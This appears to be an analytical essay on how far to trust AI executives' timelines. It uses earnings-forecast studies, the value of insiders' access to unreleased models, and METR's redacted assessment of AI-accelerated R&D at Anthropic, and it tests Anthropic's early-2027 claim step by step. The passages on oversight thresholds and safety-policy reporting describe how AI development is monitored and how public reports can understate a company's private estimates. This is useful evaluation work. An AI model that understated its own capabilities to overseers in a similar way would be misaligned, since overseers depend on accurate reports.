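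One study compares a manager whose earnings forecasts are always three cents too low with one whose forecasts are a cent too high half the time and a cent too low the other half. The second is more accurate, but the first is more useful, because investors can add three cents and get the exact figure. The study found that chief executives with consistent errors moved share prices more. The effect of consistency was two to five times as large as that of accuracy, and the effect of accuracy typically stopped being significant once the researchers allowed for consistency. Institutional investors and experienced analysts responded more to consistency, while private investors and inexperienced analysts responded more to accuracy.

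So professional investors adjust managers' forecasts for their usual error, much as a forecaster should adjust the dates from Ruth, whose milestones reliably took twice as long as she said. The correction can reverse the meaning of the news. If investors expect earnings of 50 cents a share and the manager who is always three cents low forecasts 48, they should raise their estimate to 51. Similarly, if someone expects a milestone in 24 months and Ruth says 18, her date is a reason to expect it later, because doubling it gives 36 months.

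The evidence on forecasts several years ahead is mixed. Koo and Yeung found that long-range forecasts contained new information only when they were gloomier than analysts' forecasts. But *The issuance and informativeness of management long-term earnings growth forecasts* (2018) reports that both upward and downward forecasts gave investors new information about later growth, especially where competition was high and investors monitored the company closely. The 2018 paper appeared in an academic journal, so it probably deserves more trust than Koo and Yeung's preliminary draft where they disagree. AI companies face fierce competition and close attention, which is some reason to think their executives' dates contain information, even if those dates are far too early.

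Earnings forecasts are easier to score than AI timelines. Companies report earnings every quarter under one set of accounting rules, and auditors check the annual figures, so Rogers and Stocken could score all 955 forecasts by subtraction. Nobody can do that with claims about AGI, so investors in AI companies have no comparable record of errors to learn from. Rogers and Stocken do cite evidence from Ron Kasznik that some managers issue a forecast and then adjust reported earnings to match it. AI executives have more room to adjust because they can change what the milestone means, as Amodei did when his forecast about code became a claim about many teams at Anthropic. The earnings studies therefore support the expectation that bias grows with motive, distance and difficulty of checking, but they don't show how large the bias in AI timelines is. The fivefold gap between forecast and actual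 growth, for example, is not a reason to multiply Musk's 16 months by five.

### Motives besides money

Incentives can also make a forecast too cautious. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001) examined the complaint that analysts start the year with optimistic forecasts and then lower them to a level the company can beat. In forecasts from 1983 to 1998, they found strong support for it after 1992. An AI company could do something similar by announcing a goal that it privately expects to reach early. Altman warned that OpenAI might completely fail to reach its goal of an AI research intern by September 2026. The warning may have been sincere, but a company that wanted an easy success would also have had reason to give it.

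Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some urgent language to encourage governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously. That aim is more public-spirited than selling shares, but it could also lead someone to stress the early end of a range of dates. His use of urgent language doesn't show that he shortened his timelines, though.

His estimate was five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with AI agents, so he may simply have changed his mind about the technology.

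Amodei and Altman now cite the speed of progress as a reason to slow down. Asking for a slowdown that would delay their own products has no obvious sales benefit, so it is some evidence that they are sincere. Kersting is suspicious of warnings as well. He says the companies claim that AI is so dangerous that only they can be trusted to operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. An industry-wide slowdown might also suit the leading companies, since their rivals would have to slow down too, whereas a company that pauses its own training while others carry on gives up more.

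According to The Business Times, the AI Futures Project, which has nothing to sell, now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, after moving its forecast five months earlier. OpenAI's goal for an automated AI researcher, which sounds like the easier milestone, is March 2028. If money were the main reason for early dates, independent forecasters should give later dates than the companies do. Both groups could still share the same optimism, because people who expect fast progress are also more likely to join a group that forecasts it.

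Koo and Yeung mention psychological research that would explain such optimism without dishonesty. People tend to be most optimistic about outcomes that are uncertain, far away and important to them. AGI is all of these to someone who has spent a career trying to build it.

### Statements that cost something

A statement is better evidence of belief if it would be risky to make insincerely. Statements in Anthropic's share-offering documents are one example. The 1995 law that protects good-faith forecasts excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a company takes a greater legal risk by making a forecast there than in an interview. If a company repeated its date for powerful AI in such a document, forecasters should take the date more seriously. Leaving it out would mean much less, since lawyers usually advise against including forecasts that the law doesn't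 require.

Legal risk discourages false statements more than vague ones. Anthropic's filing never defined the code contributions behind its figure of more than 90%, so an investor who later felt misled would have trouble showing what the company had promised.

Purchases of computing power are harder to interpret. Suppose a company can buy $10 billion of computing power that will be worth $30 billion to it if an automated AI researcher exists by 2028, and $5 billion otherwise. The purchase breaks even if the chance of such a researcher is 20%, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Buying therefore shows only that the company puts the chance above 20%, not that it thinks such a researcher is likely by 2028. If ordinary customers would make the computing power worth $12 billion even without an automated researcher, the purchase shows nothing about when the company expects one.

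Spending is good evidence that executives believe in a fast timeline only if it would lose money on a slow one, and outsiders rarely know enough about a company's expected sales to tell whether it would. The purchase also changes the company's incentives because, as Kersting's remark implies, a company that has spent the money needs investors to keep believing that it will pay off. Large orders are some evidence of what executives believed when they placed them, and a reason for more caution about the dates they give afterwards.

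Bets are simpler, because the terms have to be clear and the loser pays. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, has publicly offered Musk bets on his AI predictions, and Musk did not accept. Musk could have ignored the offers even if he believed his own dates, because he is busy, the money would hardly matter to him, and accepting would give a critic publicity.

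Suppose an executive who believed his date would accept such a bet 20% of the time, and one who didn't would accept 5% of the time. Someone who began with even odds on the executive's sincerity should then lower the probability only to 46% after a refusal, but raise it to 80% after an acceptance. The offers are better evidence about Marcus, because he was willing to lose money if Musk turned out to be right.

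## What access to unreleased models is worth

An executive can sincerely believe his forecast and still know no more than a careful outsider. The main reason to think he does know more is that he has seen models the public hasn't. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the overview for 80,000 Hours, gives this as a reason to take company leaders seriously. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that this access counts for little.

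### The case for listening and the case against

Todd accepts that the leaders have no special skill at forecasting and have been too optimistic. But the other experts he reviews have also forecast badly, usually in the opposite direction. Published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, though AI could arguably already do it.

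The researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave inconsistent answers. They gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could take over every occupation by 2079, although occupations are made up of tasks. The superforecasters of 2022 made predictions about the computing power used in training that have already proved false. If company leaders' dates are a few years too early and everyone else's are too late by more than that, a forecaster who ignores the leaders is left with worse sources.

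Todd says leaders have been "among the most right" but gives no scored record of their forecasts. Someone who always expects fast progress would also have looked good in the early 2020s without seeing any unreleased models. To show that access helps, Todd would need cases in which insiders changed their minds before outsiders had reason to.

Narayanan and colleagues open with something close to such a case. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most of the industry believed that models would keep improving as they got larger. Then three news reports in late 2024 revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Insiders changed their public position, including Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder best known for promoting larger models.

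The essay concedes that insiders know how unreleased models perform. But several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their methods, so the advantage is a few months at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. The three also don't think technical expertise gives insiders much of an edge, because universities have plenty of it and most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations of trends that anyone can make. Insiders also have a commercial interest in what they say. Sutskever had reason to praise larger models while OpenAI was raising money and to doubt them once he ran a startup with far less capital.

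The reversal of 2024 supports both sides. Insiders knew the new models were disappointing before the public found out through leaks, so their access gave them true and important information. But that information was about models that already existed, and in 2023 their access had not let them foresee the disappointment a year later.

### How far ahead insiders can see

Four cases with known dates give a rough size for the insiders' lead.

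| Model | Insiders had it | The public learned of it | The public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | "Many months" later, by Sam Altman's estimate |
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Not by 5 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Not by 6 October 2026 |

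Mythos has the most complete dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary hostile to Anthropic, reports that Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead". Anthropic had published results for the Preview version on 7 April, so its staff knew what the model could do about two months before the public did, and could use it about four months before the public could.

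The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models under codenames. One of them, Model 2, finished training in July, and the public first heard of it in November. OpenAI's mathematics model had at least a month's lead. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model without releasing it. Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI had been using it before that.

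A lead of about four months fits these cases and agrees with the "few months" that Narayanan and colleagues allowed. Its value depends on how far away the deadline is. Suppose an insider and an outsider forecast equally well, but the insider in effect forecasts four months later. If errors grow in proportion to the time until the event, the lead cuts the error on a one-year forecast by a third, because the insider is forecasting eight months ahead instead of twelve. If errors build up from many small independent surprises, they grow with the square root of that time, and the lead reduces them by less.

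| Deadline | Error cut if errors grow in proportion to distance | Error cut if they grow with its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 18% |
| 2 years | 17% | 9% |
| 4 years | 8% | 4% |

Access to unreleased models is a good reason to give an executive's forecast extra weight if it is due within a year. For a forecast due in four years, access hardly matters, and any regular bias in the executive's dates will probably be larger than the benefit. Even on the narrow reading, Amodei's forecast about AI-written code came true at least eight months late, which is twice the lead that access provides.

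An executive's early access also covers only his own company's models. If a rival has already released something stronger, he learns little from them that the public doesn't know. Elon Musk sees xAI's models before outsiders do, but this helps him predict superhuman AI only if those models are better than any already released.

Insiders also know their companies' plans. Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing of 26 October that it had "recently" decided to delay the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month. Amodei said on 30 November that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Knowing about such a delay would help someone predict Anthropic's next release, but it would help much less in predicting AGI, which several other companies are also trying to build.

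But a few months of extra results can also show how fast AI is improving, and the essay's argument is weaker on this point. For example, a milestone might need four more years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. It is still four years away if the latest models were a one-time jump and the old pace has returned, but only two years away if the pace has doubled for good. Someone who could tell which was true would improve a forecast by up to two years, far more than the four months in the table. Results from the unreleased models might settle this, since they are the most recent data.

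### Executives who expected too little

If access let executives see far ahead, rapid progress shouldn't take them by surprise, but in 2026 it surprised at least three of them.

Altman said in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence. This is a recollection, which is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. It also fits a little awkwardly with his October 2025 announcement that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern within eleven months. Saying that even he was surprised also makes the recent progress sound more impressive. Still, he was admitting that he had misjudged his own field, which people seldom do falsely.

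Demis Hassabis left a better record. In December 2025 he estimated that AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. His estimate reported in October 2026 was between October 2028 and October 2029. The two ranges don't overlap, so if he meant the same thing by AGI both times, at least one is wrong. The middle of his range moved about four years earlier in ten months.

Hassabis could see Google's unreleased models throughout those ten months. Whatever changed his mind by October was evidently not clear to him in December, which is consistent with those models giving him a lead of about four months. The October range may still prove wrong. A forecaster who had corrected the December date for executives' usual optimism would have moved it later, further from the range Hassabis gave in October.

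Amodei's case has already resolved. He said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at an annual rate of about eightyfold. At that rate they tripled in about three months, which would have taken nearly six at the planned rate. That is a delay ratio of about 0.5, compared with at least 2.3 for his forecast about code.

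The plan appears to have been an extrapolation. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. Across the leading companies he tracks, revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Managers tend to beat outside analysts at forecasting their own company's sales, yet here an insider extended the old trend and his forecast fell well short. One quarter is a short period to annualise, and demand for a product isn't the same thing as its abilities. But Amodei's errors don't all run in one direction, so a forecaster should not apply the ratio from his code forecast to everything he says.

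### Outsiders who expected too little

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made ten forecasts for the year, two in each of five categories. In each category, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts on 13 August in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Category | Task she gave about 80% | Status in August | Task she gave about 20% | Status in August |
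|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at a new strategy game | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph request | Not met, on track | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
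| Game design | A simple story game with two hours of play | Probably met | An excellent text adventure with ten hours of play | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal, from scratch | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so something she expected to take twelve months would take eight or nine.

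The olympiad result was decisive, since several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 in July. The result on the harder mathematics task was less clear. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers. She judged that the forecast had fallen "in spirit". The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof's computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*. A person took part, so the proof doesn't meet the "from scratch" condition either, but it hardly suggests that Cotra expected too much.

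The scorecard is weaker evidence of fast progress than her conclusion suggests. Her probabilities implied that five of the ten tasks would be met by the end of December, four from the easier column and one from the harder. If those were spread evenly over the year, about three would have been met by 13 August, when 62% of the year had gone. She counted two as met, one as probably met and one as met in spirit, so the total of three or four is close to what she predicted in January. Her figure of 30% to 50% therefore rests mostly on her impression of how early the tasks were met and how close the others were, and perhaps on her separate forecast of METR's time horizon, which already looked too low by early March.

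She also checked her forecasts early, which favours hits over misses. She delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, and overruled one of them about the birthday party. She points out that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. But in January several people whose views she respects told her that her forecasts were probably somewhat too optimistic about AI, and by August she had done better than they had.

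Other outsiders also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament that included the superforecasters, now surveys a standing panel of experts. In 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who was right about Amodei's code forecast, expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR's best estimate of the speedup at Anthropic turned out to be about 2 times.

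These cases don't show how often each group errs, because they were all found by looking for surprises in one direction, while Keenable's list came from looking in the other. They do show that outsiders weren't the only ones surprised, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are executives who had access to unreleased models. Cotra, Greenblatt, the tournament's superforecasters and most of the surveyed researchers are not executives. Cotra, working from largely public evidence, came closer on most of her questions than Hassabis did on his, though hers were narrower and only a year away.

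### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators with access to a company's data can see much of what its executives see, but they don't have its products to sell. The most thorough evaluation of this kind so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

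METR's evaluation of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and records of AI use. Anthropic turned down a small number of their requests for data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance to.

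The main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR dated each score by when most Anthropic employees could first use the model, so that released and unreleased models share a timeline, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

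Access mattered most at this step. Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure, 1.9, was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released. The difference is small and well inside the confidence interval. But with public models alone, as thezvi notes, someone could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump, and which of the two happened can move a forecast by years.

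The trend depends heavily on choices in the analysis, however. When Anthropic published its figures for Mythos Preview in April, it estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 if the faster growth began with Claude Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 if it began with the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. One strong model after the break could change the slope of the whole trend line. METR had more models to work with, but its estimate still varied.

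| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's published figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's analysis under alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes mainly from changing the assumed spread of difficulty among the benchmark tasks. The wider the gap between the hardest tasks and the rest, the larger the advance a model has made when it starts solving the hardest ones. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The low end, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration.

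METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is right, the old pace was faster and the acceleration smaller than they looked. The best models also now solve most of the benchmark tasks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

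METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it also drew on evidence besides the index, much of which the public can't see.

### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute use is growing, but no faster than before. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the reasoning that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

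METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been working at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

The staff's own estimates of their productivity were much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

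A twelvefold gain for individuals can also fit with a doubling for the company. Suppose half of a research project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instant, the project would run only twice as fast. In practice AI also changes which experiments people attempt. One researcher said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try many more.

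METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Staff described "signs of life", suggesting this might soon change. METR also saw no convincing evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of these limits had changed several times as more data arrived.

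### What METR could not settle or show

The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and gains there may not carry over to open-ended work. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, METR says its estimate could be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also says the estimate could be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects grew.

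A larger problem is that readers can't check most of it. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so even a full report might not have settled the question.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would also justify withholding nearly any evidence strong enough to settle the question.

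Bot Mutiny records further weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An evaluator in that position is more independent than an executive, but not completely independent.

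The finding is somewhat more credible because, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. An executive who has spent years predicting fast progress would have announced the same result whether the data supported it strongly or only weakly.

thezvi draws a different lesson and asks why the report surprised anyone. People inside the companies had been saying loudly that what they knew pointed to short timelines, and outsiders could have believed them. It is a fair rebuke to anyone who had ignored insiders altogether. But insiders had also been confident in early 2025 about dates that then passed, and outsiders had no way to tell which confident statements rested on data. METR's contribution was to look at the data and attach a range to the answer.

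That range still leaves the date of a milestone years away very uncertain. The milestone that needs four years of progress at the old pace would arrive in 24 months at twice that pace, 37 months at 1.3 times and 16 months at 3 times. So even people who had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's unreleased results would have to treat dates 21 months apart as plausible, before considering whether the pace will change again. An executive who names a single year from the same data is claiming more precision than the data supports.

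### What Anthropic published and what it knew

METR's access also let it compare a company's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely before it crosses that threshold. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

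According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

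METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

Executives' public claims can therefore understate the pace of progress even when the company has better information. Crossing the threshold brings obligations, which gave Anthropic a reason to stay below it, but a fast pace would have appealed to investors a few months before the share sale. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, or whether either did. The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so either statement might be defended as honest.

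An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, shows what evaluators can add even when they agree with a company. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It also found flaws that checking only the conclusion would have missed. Anthropic's staff survey was too small and badly framed, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

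On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic amended its stock market filing to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's reason as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had seen in current models. In the technical document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the filing is partly a forecast.

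Anthropic's forecast deserves more weight than most of what executives say in interviews because it appeared in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. It also concerned the company's own models over the near future, where inside information is most useful. It did not give a date for powerful AI.

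## Weighing one live claim step by step

In March 2025, Anthropic predicted when powerful AI would arrive. The period it named ends within months, so the prediction is a good one for trying out the methods described so far.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic worded the date differently in two documents. On its web page about its advice to the White House, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is weaker and extends the window to the end of 2027. In the submission, Anthropic also predicted without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", so before January 2029. The web page credits the expectation to Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei wrote there only that powerful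 AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make these sentences testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50%, "could" like perhaps 25%, and the sentence about the Administration like maybe 80% by January 2029. He settled on reading them together as about 50% by early 2027.

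How much a miss would count against Anthropic depends on the probability it meant. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the company is overconfident and its claims of this kind come true 10% of the time. If it meant 50%, a miss is 1.8 times as likely under that hypothesis as under good calibration (0.9/0.5). If it meant 25%, a miss is only 1.2 times as likely (0.9/0.75), which is almost no evidence of overconfidence.

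Greenblatt then asked what powerful AI would be able to do. He inferred three abilities from Amodei's essay:

- It could run AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would.
- It could do nearly all the research work that people can do remotely at most companies in most scientific fields.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

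He proposed calling the claim clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, so the July date gives Anthropic two extra months.

If AI can't automate AI research by July, Anthropic was wrong, but success wouldn't prove it right, because its list of properties also includes Nobel-level ability in biology and the control of laboratory equipment. Greenblatt chose automated AI research as the minimum partly because employees of AI companies could judge it easily. Outsiders may have to wait longer, since Anthropic never promised to release the system. Greenblatt expects strong public evidence to appear soon anyway, which seems a little optimistic after Anthropic's cuts to METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained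 that the report "is missing too much".

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was the trend in METR's time horizon, which would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of what AI would need to replace a company's engineers. He thought that beating the trend by enough would probably require a breakthrough of a kind that has come about once a decade.

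### Checking the path during 2026

Forecasters can learn something before July, because a system this capable is unlikely to appear without warning. Anthropic published no milestones for 2026, so Greenblatt worked some out. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. Anthropic's date was six months earlier than the scenario's, so 27 months of the scenario's progress had to fit into 17 months. The resulting schedule, which can be called the fast path, ends with powerful AI in March 2027.

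He himself forecast that progress would be three to four times slower. He expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 does on the fast path, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast as they would without AI.

*My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, puts the speed-up of research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In August the AI Futures Project collected estimates ranging from 1.04 to 1.2 times in a METR study up to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt's estimate was 1.7 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2.

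| Month | Engineers' speed-up on the fast path | Tasks AI usually completes on the fast path | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day of engineering | About 1.6 times |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | 1.04 to 4 times, in the August collection |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months | OpenAI's agents alone finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks (October) |
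| December 2026 | Full automation of research engineering | All of them | AI still unable to make the most important contributions alone (METR, October) |

On these measures, 2026 fell well short of the fast path. OpenAI's agents had not clearly reached the March marker by October, although research tasks at OpenAI differ from engineering tasks at Anthropic. Greenblatt's own forecast looks slightly too slow. His August figure of 1.7 covers all human work in AI research, which AI speeds up less than engineering, so the figure for engineers alone probably passed 1.75 some months before he expected.

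Two other measures look much better for Anthropic. On the fast path, AI would rebuild very large programs, such as the compiler for the programming language Rust, from scratch by October or November, as long as the result was easy to check. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of such tasks even when they would take a person years or decades. The forecast for 90% reliability is only hours or days of human work. So the fast path may have been about right for the work that is easiest to check.

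The second is METR's report on Anthropic, which estimates that AI itself multiplies the pace of progress there by roughly 1.7. METR measured the whole company, but the milestones in the table are about engineers. Greenblatt estimated in the Redwood Research post that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since research also needs computing power and good ideas. By that conversion, METR's 1.7 would correspond to engineers working ten times as fast, which is beyond the fast path's September marker.

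Few people would accept that result, and at least one step in the reasoning is probably wrong. AI may help with choosing experiments as well as with code, or METR's figure may be too high. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from late November, that AI's R&D-relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. But the fact that Greenblatt tabulated the engineers' figures is not a good reason to look only at those.

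### Why the same year should move two people in opposite directions

A forecaster would probably say that AI progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than Anthropic's date required. Greenblatt had written in advance that, in this case, he would move to shorter timelines and Anthropic should move to longer ones, though the details might matter.

The same evidence can make one person expect AI sooner and another expect it later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose powerful AI could arrive by mid-2027, between then and the end of 2030, or after 2030. A middling 2026 has a 30% chance in the first case, 60% in the second and 15% in the third.

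| | By mid-2027 | Mid-2027 to 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, before 2026 | 6% | 24% | 70% |
| Sceptic, after a middling 2026 | 7% | 54% | 39% |
| Believer, before 2026 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Believer, after a middling 2026 | 39% | 55% | 6% |

Both people gave the evidence the same probabilities, and both moved towards the middle period. They still disagree about 2027, but much less about the decade. The sceptic moved further because he had put most of his belief on a period in which a year like 2026 would have been unusual.

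People at Anthropic seem to have moved in the expected direction. Greenblatt knew of nobody there except Amodei and Jack Clark with timelines as short as the company's. In May 2026 Clark gave a 30% chance that by 2027 an AI would build its successor with no human involved. That milestone is close to Greenblatt's minimum test, and anyone who still believed the March 2025 wording would have given it at least 50%. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027. He was speaking for himself, but his date is also after the company's window.

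### How many sources five executives are

Amodei, Clark, Musk, Altman and Hassabis have all said that very capable AI is a few years away at most. Their agreement supports Anthropic's date less than it seems to because, as with the claims of 2025, if one of them is wrong, the others probably are too.

Suppose each man's error has a part that all five share and a part of his own, and the shared part accounts for 70% of the variance (the average squared error). Averaging the five forecasts leaves the shared part untouched and cuts the individual part to a fifth. The variance of the average is then 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76 of one man's. Five independent sources would have brought it down to 0.2. Since 1/0.76 is about 1.3, the five executives carry the information of about 1.3 independent ones. The general formula is

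effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

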